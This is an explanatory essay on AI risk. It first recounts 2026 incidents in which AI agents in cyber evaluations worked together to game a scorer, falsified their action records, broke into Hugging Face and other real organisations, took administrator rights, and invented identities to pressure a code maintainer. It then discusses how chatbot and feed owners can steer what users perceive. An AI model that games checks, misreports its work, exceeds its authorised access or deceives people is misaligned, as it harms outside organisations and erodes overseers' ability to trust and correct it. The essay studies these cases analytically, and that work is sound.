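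Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any exercise without attacking anything. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check, based on the record of their actions, would disqualify anyone who hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to get past it by swapping the target programs for easier ones, falsifying their own records or tampering with the scoring. One agent did much of the organising and at first sent perhaps a fifth of all the assignments on the board.

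The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next morning the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on the company's servers, and other agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had already spent some hours on the message board.

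By July 13 the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents could also have changed its private source code, but the company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

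### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions as the main motive for about 30.

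These figures are rough, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and the two motives overlap. The difference still matters somewhat, because an agent that steals answers is cheating on a test, while one that studies the scorer to deceive it is working against the methods people use to check AI systems.

In either version, the agents pursued a passing mark, whether or not they had done the exercise. This is specification gaming, as with the boat that circled for points, except that here it harmed an outside company. OpenAI also found a plausible cause in the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, so the training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer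 systems became more common during one training run. This is better evidence for the second step of the argument, that systems acquire unintended goals, than most of what Hadshar had.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. One noted this in its reasoning and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another was helping with the hacking but vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, saying this would be social engineering. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

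The agents also gathered access before they knew what to do with it, much as instrumental convergence would predict. The classifier found a general interest in shared credentials or infrastructure in 66 of the 100 agents. They often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful for the group.

The agents did not put their own continued operation first, however. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might help the others. One still had a very large budget when the rest pressed it to finish early for such an experiment. It had already seen its flag and believed this would disqualify it. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." This looks very little like the behavior of a machine bent on survival, though it is compatible with instrumental convergence, the idea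 that staying on is useful only as far as it serves a goal.

All of this depends on transcripts that nobody could read in full. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. For example, when one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

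### Who noticed, and whether the fixes held

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, cut off their access on July 13, and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. By then it had reported the matter to law enforcement, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Between the two announcements, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on July 20, after an alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

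Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI could have known much earlier what its agents were doing. Agents in training began leaving one another notes in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen some of them doing so and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service without the old messages and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

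After the attack, on July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Other agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems that day. On July 20 OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and within five days it had stopped all use of the research model. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing the details of the attack.

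These returns were not resistance to being switched off, because the agents that got out on July 8 were new runs and those of July 19 ran on a different model. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one posted a notice telling the others that the credentials no longer worked. The falsified records, which appeared in at least 96 transcripts (about 7 percent), come closer to resistance. But the fakes that investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned mostly about fooling the automated scorer and only rarely about hiding from people. So OpenAI failed for more than two months to correct agents that put up little resistance, which is worrying in a different way.

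### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began the review on July 23, found the incidents the next day and tried to notify the organisations on July 27. It had not yet reached one of them when it published, and the other two had not noticed the break-ins.

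The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left them connected to the internet. Claude did not have to break through a barrier, as OpenAI's agents had done, and at least at first it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

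Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address. The model thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and it tried several ways to get money for one. Early on, it had reasoned that all this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

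The last model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.) That explanation is fair for the early part of each run, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company, or for Mythos 5, which considered that possibility and persuaded itself otherwise. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 behaved worse than it should have. It adds that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

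### The British tests

AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they could do if misused. On July 28, its staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and opened an investigation within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. They found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

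In the most disturbing case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Dunton's (2026) *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that they invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. The AI Security Institute (AISI) saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not expected anything so severe. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone, according to a passage from its technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

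The institute lists five factors that may have contributed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of instructions about what the agents must not do online. The lack of instructions is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because a human tester with the same instructions would hardly have assumed that it was fine to invent several people and use them to pressure a stranger.

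Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, while Anthropic's six out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the tasks differed and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI's case also shows how quickly a low rate can change. Even if "tens of thousands" of agents meant only 20,000, no more than 6 percent of them used the message board, but nearly all of those already established there when the attack began joined it.

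| Case | Was the goal wrong? | Did agents exceed their authority? | Did they resist correction? | Did they seek lasting power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Yes: a passing mark by any means | Yes, and many recognised it | Slightly: some falsified records to fool a scorer | They took administrator rights, apparently for use in the test |
| Anthropic's three models | Mostly no: they pursued the assigned flag | Yes, though often believing the targets were simulated | No sign of it, and one stopped unprompted | No sign of it |
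| AISI's agents | Unclear: they were trying to solve the assigned challenge | Yes, though nobody had told them the limits | Unclear: the known deception targeted an outsider | Unclear: they tried to plant code in other people's software |

### A predicted failure or bad engineering?

The evidence is strongest that AI agents exceeded their authority and weakest that they gained lasting power, so people can read the incidents in two ways. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, which Pinsent Masons reports some commentators suspected, that it was a publicity stunt.

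One reading is that companies made ordinary mistakes with powerful software. OpenAI set persistent models impossible exercises, let them share a service it had failed to secure, and ignored alarms. Anthropic left a connection open. An Australian report in Country News concluded from AISI's case that the safeguards around agent testing were lax. The agents also did not appear to be trying to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious in mapping what it could do.

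The other reading is that these were early and mild examples of what the argument for loss of control predicts. Nobody at OpenAI told an agent to attack Hugging Face or to organise hundreds of others. The agents did it because it seemed useful for a goal they had picked up in training, and they rarely stopped when they recognised that it was not allowed. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorization. On this reading, the agents' lack of malice is not reassuring, because the argument for loss of control does not assume that AI systems are malicious.

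The two readings are more compatible than they seem. The fourth and fifth steps of the argument are that people will give AI systems the opportunity to do damage and will fail to correct them in time. Every careless decision at OpenAI is therefore evidence for those steps as well as for bad engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect companies to learn from small accidents before they trust AI with anything important, can point out that OpenAI eventually shut the model down and tightened its controls. However, its first attempt at a fix, in early July, lasted about two days.

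The readings differ on what would happen if the engineering were good. If the failures came from broken tasks and loose instructions, the behaviour should almost disappear when the tasks are solvable, the limits are clear and the usual safeguards are on. In preliminary results from OpenAI, its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This large improvement favours the engineering reading, but if the original rate had been 5 percent, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 500 attacks in a million runs.

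Evidence of what agents do with access they no longer need would also help. The agent that handed out many assignments in July was looking for a route through Hugging Face's systems to its exercise's target program, and it seemed to stop pursuing this when others found no connection. That suggests a narrow goal, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that kept its access after finishing its task, or hid that access from people and not just from an automated scorer, would be much stronger evidence for the fifth step. Similar attacks in ordinary use, with safeguards on and nobody asking the model to hack anything, would be too.

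Lowenstein, another law firm, observed after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry but show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that when METR called for those investigations, it had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. A longer list like METR's shows that such behaviour is fairly widespread, but it doesn't explain what causes it.

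METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then test whether the same model still attacked anyone when given a solvable task or clearer limits, and whether models whose training never rewarded cheating behave better. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the research model behind most of the July attack because OpenAI had already closed off access to it, and their investigation did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. The explanation that training rewarded the model for cheating therefore comes only from OpenAI.

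## The argument that AI controls people through what they perceive

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things that OpenAI had not wanted. The information-infrastructure account is more concerned with AI systems that do what their owners want. Its defenders have rarely set out their reasoning step by step, as Carlsmith did for runaway AI, but most versions depend on five premises:

1. People act on beliefs that they form largely from mediated information, which reaches them through other people or machines.
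2. A few AI systems select or compose much of that information.
3. A few people can change those systems' settings cheaply and without users noticing.
4. Such changes move beliefs or conduct enough to matter.
5. Correction is hard, because people would learn of the problem through the same systems.

Few people dispute the first premise. Almost nobody has counted the votes in a national election or measured inflation themselves, yet people accept governments based on reported vote counts and ask for pay rises based on reported inflation. The second premise already holds for feeds and search engines, and is becoming true of chatbots. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

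All five premises could be true without a catastrophe following. An owner who shifts a few thousand votes would satisfy them, and so would one who decides what a whole country believes for twenty years. Only the second case comes close to an existential risk, so a defender of this account has to say both whether there is an effect and how large it would be.

### A machine that does as it is told

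In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, imagined a machine for governing (*machine à gouverner*). It would collect information on production, markets and average human psychology, and calculate what people were most likely to do next. The state that owned it would be better informed than anyone it dealt with, and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation.

Dubarle was reviewing a book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener answered him in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to control humanity by itself. He saw the real danger as one person or group using such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to control everyone else. He added that leaders might control people without the machine,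 through political techniques just as indifferent to human possibility.

He also explained that the great variety of human behaviour had protected people so far, because machines could not yet account for it. That protection is weaker now, since a chatbot can discuss each user's worries in the user's own words.

Wiener feared both the machine's owner and the machine itself, and apparently saw no conflict between the two. A few pages later he warns about machines that grant wishes too literally, as the monkey's paw does in W. W. Jacobs's story, and about learning machines that will be "in no way obliged" to decide as people would have decided. The boat described earlier, which circled for points, is an example of a machine that took its goal too literally.

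In *The story of humans versus machines*, an extract in Literary Hub from his book *The Means of Prediction* (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy describes AI as software that maximizes some measurable quantity. Whoever owns the data, computers, expertise and energy usually picks that quantity. Kasy thinks AI that harms people has usually optimized well for its owner, whereas computer scientists tend to treat the harm as a sign that it has optimized badly. He cites Facebook feeds and Google results, which he says are there to maximize clicks on advertisements.

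Kasy's argument describes a feed well but fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, since OpenAI neither wanted that attack nor profited from it. He has therefore identified only one source of harm. But his argument is awkward for people who work on loss of control, because making AI more obedient does nothing to protect the public from an owner who gives it bad instructions. It may even make things worse, since a chatbot that reliably follows instructions is more useful to whoever writes them.

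### Control without walls

Deleuze (1990), in *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, described a kind of power that works by constant adjustment. The philosopher Michel Foucault had written about societies that discipline people in enclosed places such as schools, barracks, factories and prisons. Each place had its own rules, and a worker who went home left the factory's rules behind. Deleuze thought this system was breaking down and that computers would make it possible to control people outside these enclosures. He compared the enclosures to moulds and the new control to a sieve whose mesh keeps changing.

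His clearest illustration comes from Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people open barriers with an electronic card that may not work on a given day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the computer that tracks everyone's position is what counts, not the barrier. He also mentions codes that allow or refuse access to information, which brings the essay closer to perception. He does not discuss the fact that people know when their card fails but have no barrier to notice when their search results omit an article.

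Deleuze gives no evidence in the usual sense, only examples that he himself calls very small. He contributes the idea that power can work like a dial, which its holder turns a little every day. The weights in ranking algorithms fit this description closely, though he wrote it in 1990, before most people had heard of the web.

In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns describe how such control might operate on data. They use the term *algorithmic governmentality* for the automated collection and analysis of huge amounts of data in order to model, anticipate and influence what people may do. It has three stages, which merge in practice. First, organisations collect the traces that people leave behind, often without a specific use in mind. Software then finds correlations in the data without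 starting from a hypothesis. Finally, the organisations use these correlations to anticipate and influence behaviour. Increasingly, they do this by changing people's surroundings instead of giving orders, which makes disobedience less and less likely without forbidding anything.

Their example is a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa and sees a price of 180 euros. She checks other sites, returns half an hour later and finds that the price is now 230 euros. The airline's software has classed her as a captive traveller, and the sudden rise alarms her into buying. On a different computer, the flight still costs 180 euros. Rouvroy and Berns don't name the airline or report a systematic test, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. It also shows why the fourth premise includes conduct as well as belief, since the airline has no interest in the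 traveller's opinions and only needs her to react before she has thought about it.

Rouvroy (2013) writes in *The end(s) of critique* that whether such predictions are accurate is "not really crucial" to the argument. Her concern is that people who rely on predictions that seem to work stop interpreting events, arguing over standards and asking one another for reasons. Software can apply a profile to someone without asking her anything, whereas a court has to hear the person it judges. This position is coherent, because a worthless prediction can still lead a bank to refuse someone a loan. But it doesn't support the premise about beliefs and conduct, because an owner who tries to steer people with worthless predictions will mostly fail.

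Karen Yeung, also a legal scholar, connected this work to behavioural economics. A *nudge* is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, that leaves every option available. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) named the digital version, which software can adapt to each person and continually revise as that person responds. For example, a map application can show each driver different routes and learn from the turns they take. The paper concerns this kind of guidance more than fully automated decisions. The driver still decides, but the designer has shaped the "informational choice context".

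Ordinary nudges are weaker than their reputation suggests. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American nudge units. The published nudges raised the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the units' nudges raised it by only 1.4. The gap exists partly because journals prefer to publish striking results. Most of these nudges were letters and emails, so the trials don't establish how well constantly updated, personalised nudges would work. But the small effects are a reason to measure how well such nudges work before calling them powerful.

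### Who holds the settings

The British barrister Jamie Susskind took the argument into political theory with *Future Politics* (2018), which distinguishes three ways that technology exerts power. It can force people to act in certain ways, as when a self-driving car won't exceed the speed limit. It can scrutinize people, who tend to behave better when they know they are being watched. It can also control what they perceive. In an interview with the Centre for Public Impact, Susskind said that the "slice of reality" people see will determine their political priorities and what reaches the agenda. The distinction is useful because control of perception, unlike scrutiny, works best when people don't know about it.

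Susskind concludes that citizens need to hold more than governments to account. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), he predicted that treating the state as the only political body they need to hold to account would become outdated. In his view, the owners of a popular feed have political power even if they never use it for politics.

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies have a financial motive to influence their users. In her account, companies such as Google discovered that the data left over from running their services could predict what users would do, and that advertisers would pay for the predictions. Influencing behaviour is the surest way to make predictions about it come true, so in her view competition pushed the companies from watching people towards steering them. She points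 to the game Pokémon Go, whose players walked to shops and restaurants to catch imaginary creatures. Some of those businesses had paid the game's maker for the visitors, which many players probably did not know.

The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what would make this kind of power legitimate. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025) is about *algorithmic intermediaries*, systems that stand between people and shape how they deal with one another, as a platform does between a writer and her readers. Lazar argues that whoever runs such a system governs those relations, so it is fair to ask what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and what entitles them to it. Good results settle only some of these questions. If an owner edits a chatbot and its answers become more accurate, users benefit, but they had no say in the change and the owner can reverse it next week.

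All of these writers describe a machine controlled by a person or a company, but an information system could also dominate people without anyone intending it. In *Domination*, Butterick imagines an advanced AI that emerges by accident and is "brutally stupid". It needs people to maintain the power grid, and the easiest way to get their help is to manipulate them, much as internet advertising already does. He calls it an "ad network gone rogue" and expects it to give people things they like for a long time before anyone notices a problem. Butterick, who says he is no cognitive scientist, offers this as a thought experiment. It shows that control through perception does not logically require an obedient machine, but his version faces every difficulty of the argument for loss of control, including the need to explain why nobody would switch the machine off.

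### What happened when xAI edited Grok

In 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The same year Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, predicted that AI would be more like a utility: cheap, reliable and "almost invisible except when it blinks off". McKelvey and Roberge's *Recursive Power* treats the two pictures as parts of one continuum rather than as opposites. Musk has since supplied an example. xAI put Grok into his social network X, and in 2025 xAI employees showed how easily an owner can adjust the invisible kind of AI.

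On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball or the name of a television channel. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. In February, it had blamed an employee for an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

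The May edit took about as little effort as a change to a mass medium can, since one person made it in the middle of the night. But users noticed within hours because Grok brought up South Africa so often in irrelevant contexts.

The July changes were more deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of mainstream media. Early in July, xAI instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims and later apologized. It blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

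Presumably nobody at xAI wanted that result. The company could write a new instruction in a minute but could not predict what the model would do with it, which limits the power of whoever controls the settings. The same week, the programmer Simon Willison asked a new version of Grok for its view on Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search X for Musk's posts before answering. He found nothing in its instructions that told it to do this, and his best guess was that the model had inferred who owned it.

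A quieter change was closer to what the argument predicts. On July 10 a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low fertility rates instead. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times. By July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while some on social questions had moved to the left.

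So the owner of a large chatbot can change its politics quickly and at almost no cost. Whether anyone notices depends on how carefully the owner does it, but the evidence on this is biased because only the cases someone noticed can be studied. The reporters also measured Grok's answers, not their effect on readers, so their comparison can't show that anyone who read about fertility rates came to worry about them.

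### When governments set the terms

China has gone furthest in telling companies what their models may say. Since August 2023 its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, compared with under 3 percent for the models from OpenAI and Meta. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The difference persisted when the questions were in English, so a lack of uncensored Chinese training text probably doesn't explain all of it.

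The policy is public, which seems to count against the idea of hidden settings, but a particular omission can still be hard to see. A user who gets a refusal knows there is something to look for elsewhere, but a user who gets a short, fluent answer that leaves out an event may not realize anything is missing. Outsiders can sometimes reverse the censorship. DeepSeek lets anyone download its R1 model, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer the forbidden questions. That version doesn't help a user in China who opens the official app.

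A government can also try to influence models it doesn't regulate by filling the web with its own material. Waight and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found large amounts of text from Chinese state media in public collections of Chinese training data. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models were also more favourable when asked in Chinese than in English. This is good evidence of an effect, although the Chinese state has spent decades producing these texts for human readers, and few other governments could match the volume.

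The evidence about Russia is more mixed. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for search engines and AI companies than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. In *LLM grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that only 5 percent of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to a Pravda site, often to say that the claim was false or unproven.

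The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard asked only about false claims that the network had spread, and in many questions it treated the claim as true or asked for help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda clustered in answers on obscure topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Chatbots may cite propaganda when they have no better source. This weakness falls far short of Moscow controlling what chatbots tell the world, and publishing a decent article on the same topic may be enough to fix it. On present evidence, people outside an AI company have far less influence on its model than the people who write the model's instructions.

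The US government has used its purchasing power to try to influence how language models answer. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

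A supporter could describe the order as a defence against the danger this argument identifies. If a few employees can bias a model without telling anyone, a large customer has reason to insist that they don't, and the order allows companies to show compliance by disclosing their instructions to the model. A critic could object that an administration which names one ideology as a distortion has already taken a side about what is neutral. The text of the order fits both descriptions. The order is public and covers only what federal agencies buy, so it doesn't show that any chatbot now answers ordinary users differently. But a company might prefer to train one model for everybody rather than keep a separate one for the government, and it would have no duty to announce this.

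### Are the warnings just advertising?

The writer Cory Doctorow accepts that the big technology companies are too powerful but denies that they can control minds. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a reply to Zuboff, he points out that much of the evidence for their powers of persuasion comes from what they tell advertisers. A company that sells advertising has a strong incentive to boast that it can make people buy things. Critics who repeat the boast as a warning may be helping the company find customers.

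Doctorow has simpler explanations for most of what looks like mind control. One is that advertisers find people who already want something. Diapers sell well in a maternity ward because the parents there already need them. Another is ordinary lying, which works on people who don't know the facts. His most important explanation is monopoly. If nearly everyone uses one search engine, its mistakes and ranking choices affect nearly everyone, even if it isn't especially good at persuading people. He therefore wants governments to break up the largest companies and make it easier for users to leave them.

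This is a serious objection to Zuboff, who relies heavily on companies' claims about themselves. It weakens the five premises much less. They require only an effect large enough to matter, not mind control, and an owner can often produce one by leaving things out. A person who never hears about a protest will not attend it, however independent her mind is. In his own point about search engines, Doctorow grants that a few systems select much of what people see and that the selection has consequences. He disagrees mainly about the remedy.

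Small effects can also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 20 million users in a country, that a tenth of them ask it about an election, and that a slanted answer changes the vote of 2 in every 100 who ask. That would change 40,000 votes, which would matter in a close election but in few others. The estimate depends mostly on the assumed 2 in 100, and the true rate is an empirical question. Doctorow wrote before chatbots could argue with people one at a time, and researchers have since run controlled trials of how far chatbots move opinion, as well as experiments on feeds. His warning still applies to anyone who relies on marketing claims instead of those studies.

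### Rival sources and old editors

Another objection is that people have more than one source. Someone who distrusts Grok can ask a rival chatbot, read a newspaper or call a friend. If rival owners lean in different directions, their effects may partly cancel out. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that only 7 percent of respondents to its international survey used chatbots for news each week, though 15 percent of those under 25 did. Both figures are more than a year old and probably too low now.

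Competition protects people, but they can overestimate that protection if they only count sources. Many apps with different names run on models from the same few companies, so a hidden change to one model can reach people who believe they are comparing independent opinions. Few people check an answer that sounds reasonable.

People have also never had unfiltered news. Editors chose what went on the front page long before ranking systems existed, and many newspaper owners had politics of their own. But this history is not very reassuring, because the older media did influence people. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns whose companies had not. The channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the vote by between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points. That was tiny compared with the margin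 in most places, but far more than the margin in Florida that decided that year's presidential election.

Still, a Fox viewer and a critic of Fox can watch the same broadcast and argue about it. Neighbours who bought the same newspaper in 1950 got the same front page, and a library kept a copy. A feed or a chatbot can give each person something different and leave no public record. Rouvroy and Berns mention the fear that this kind of filtering will destroy common experience. It also removes evidence, which is the more practical problem. If two neighbours get different answers from a chatbot, neither can easily tell whether its owner intended the difference, they phrased their questions differently, or the model varied by chance.

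That makes correction harder, though the record so far doesn't show that it's impossible. Users spotted the South Africa replies on X, which Musk owns, and spread the news there. Newspapers he doesn't own then reported it. In China, by contrast, the same authorities regulate chatbots, search engines and the press, so a censored answer is much less likely to be contradicted. Dubarle wrote that a governing machine could produce stable results only if most of the players were sufficiently ignorant or were willing to leave their decisions to a few others. Otherwise people would react to the predictions and spoil them.

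Slow changes are the hardest to catch, because someone must have kept the old answers for comparison. The New York Times could compare versions of Grok from different weeks only because xAI had been publishing the bot's instructions since the scandal in May. If a company makes the same change through training, it won't appear in the published instructions, and outsiders will have to find it by asking the model the same questions every month.

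## What ranking in feeds and search does to opinion

Researchers can test whether a change in ranking moves opinion by dividing people into groups at random, changing the order of what one group sees, and asking everyone the same questions afterwards. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and imitation search engines have found results ranging from no detectable change to a shift of almost 19 percentage points. The fourth premise of the information-infrastructure account is that changed settings move beliefs or conduct enough to matter. These results suggest that it holds in some conditions and not in others.

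### How a ranking system puts posts in order

When someone opens a social media app, its ranking system first gathers candidates, which may be hundreds of posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. For each post it predicts how likely this user is to react in certain ways, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. The predictions come from a model that has learned from earlier reactions. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight that the owner has set, and adds up the results:

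score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sign Σ means "add up", here over all the possible reactions. Finally, the system shows the posts in order of score, highest first, and records what the user does so that it can make better predictions next time.

Suppose post A is a photograph of a friend's garden, and the system gives it a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B is a sneer at people who vote for the other party, with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.09. If the owner raises the weight of a reply to 10, B ranks first, with a score of 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 to A's 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

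Real weights can be more lopsided than this. When Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in 2023, the documentation listed a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a like, and B would have scored about three times as high as A. An engineer may raise the weight of replies simply because conversations bring people back to the app, without preferring sneers to gardens.

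### When changing the user raises the score

Because the system learns from reactions, it can reinforce them. If someone replies to two angry political posts, the system predicts that she is more likely to reply to similar ones, so it shows her more of them and she has more chances to reply. In this mild case, the system exaggerates a taste she already had. But it could also get more reactions by giving her a new taste. A person absorbed in a political quarrel may react more often, and more predictably, than one with moderate views and many interests. If so, a system that maximizes reactions over several months would do better by drawing people into such quarrels.

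Whether a system learns to do this depends on how engineers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, calls an incentive to change users *present* if changing them would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn to change users, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. For example, a system trained only on whether the user clicks the next item gets no credit for the extra clicks a changed user makes next month, so the incentive stays hidden, even though the company would profit from those clicks.

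Krueger and colleagues found that a seemingly innocent change in training can reveal a system's incentive to change its own future inputs. When they added an outer layer of training that favoured whichever versions of a system performed best over time, some systems learned to improve their results this way. They used extremely simple artificial environments so that they could be confident a system would act on any incentive its training revealed.

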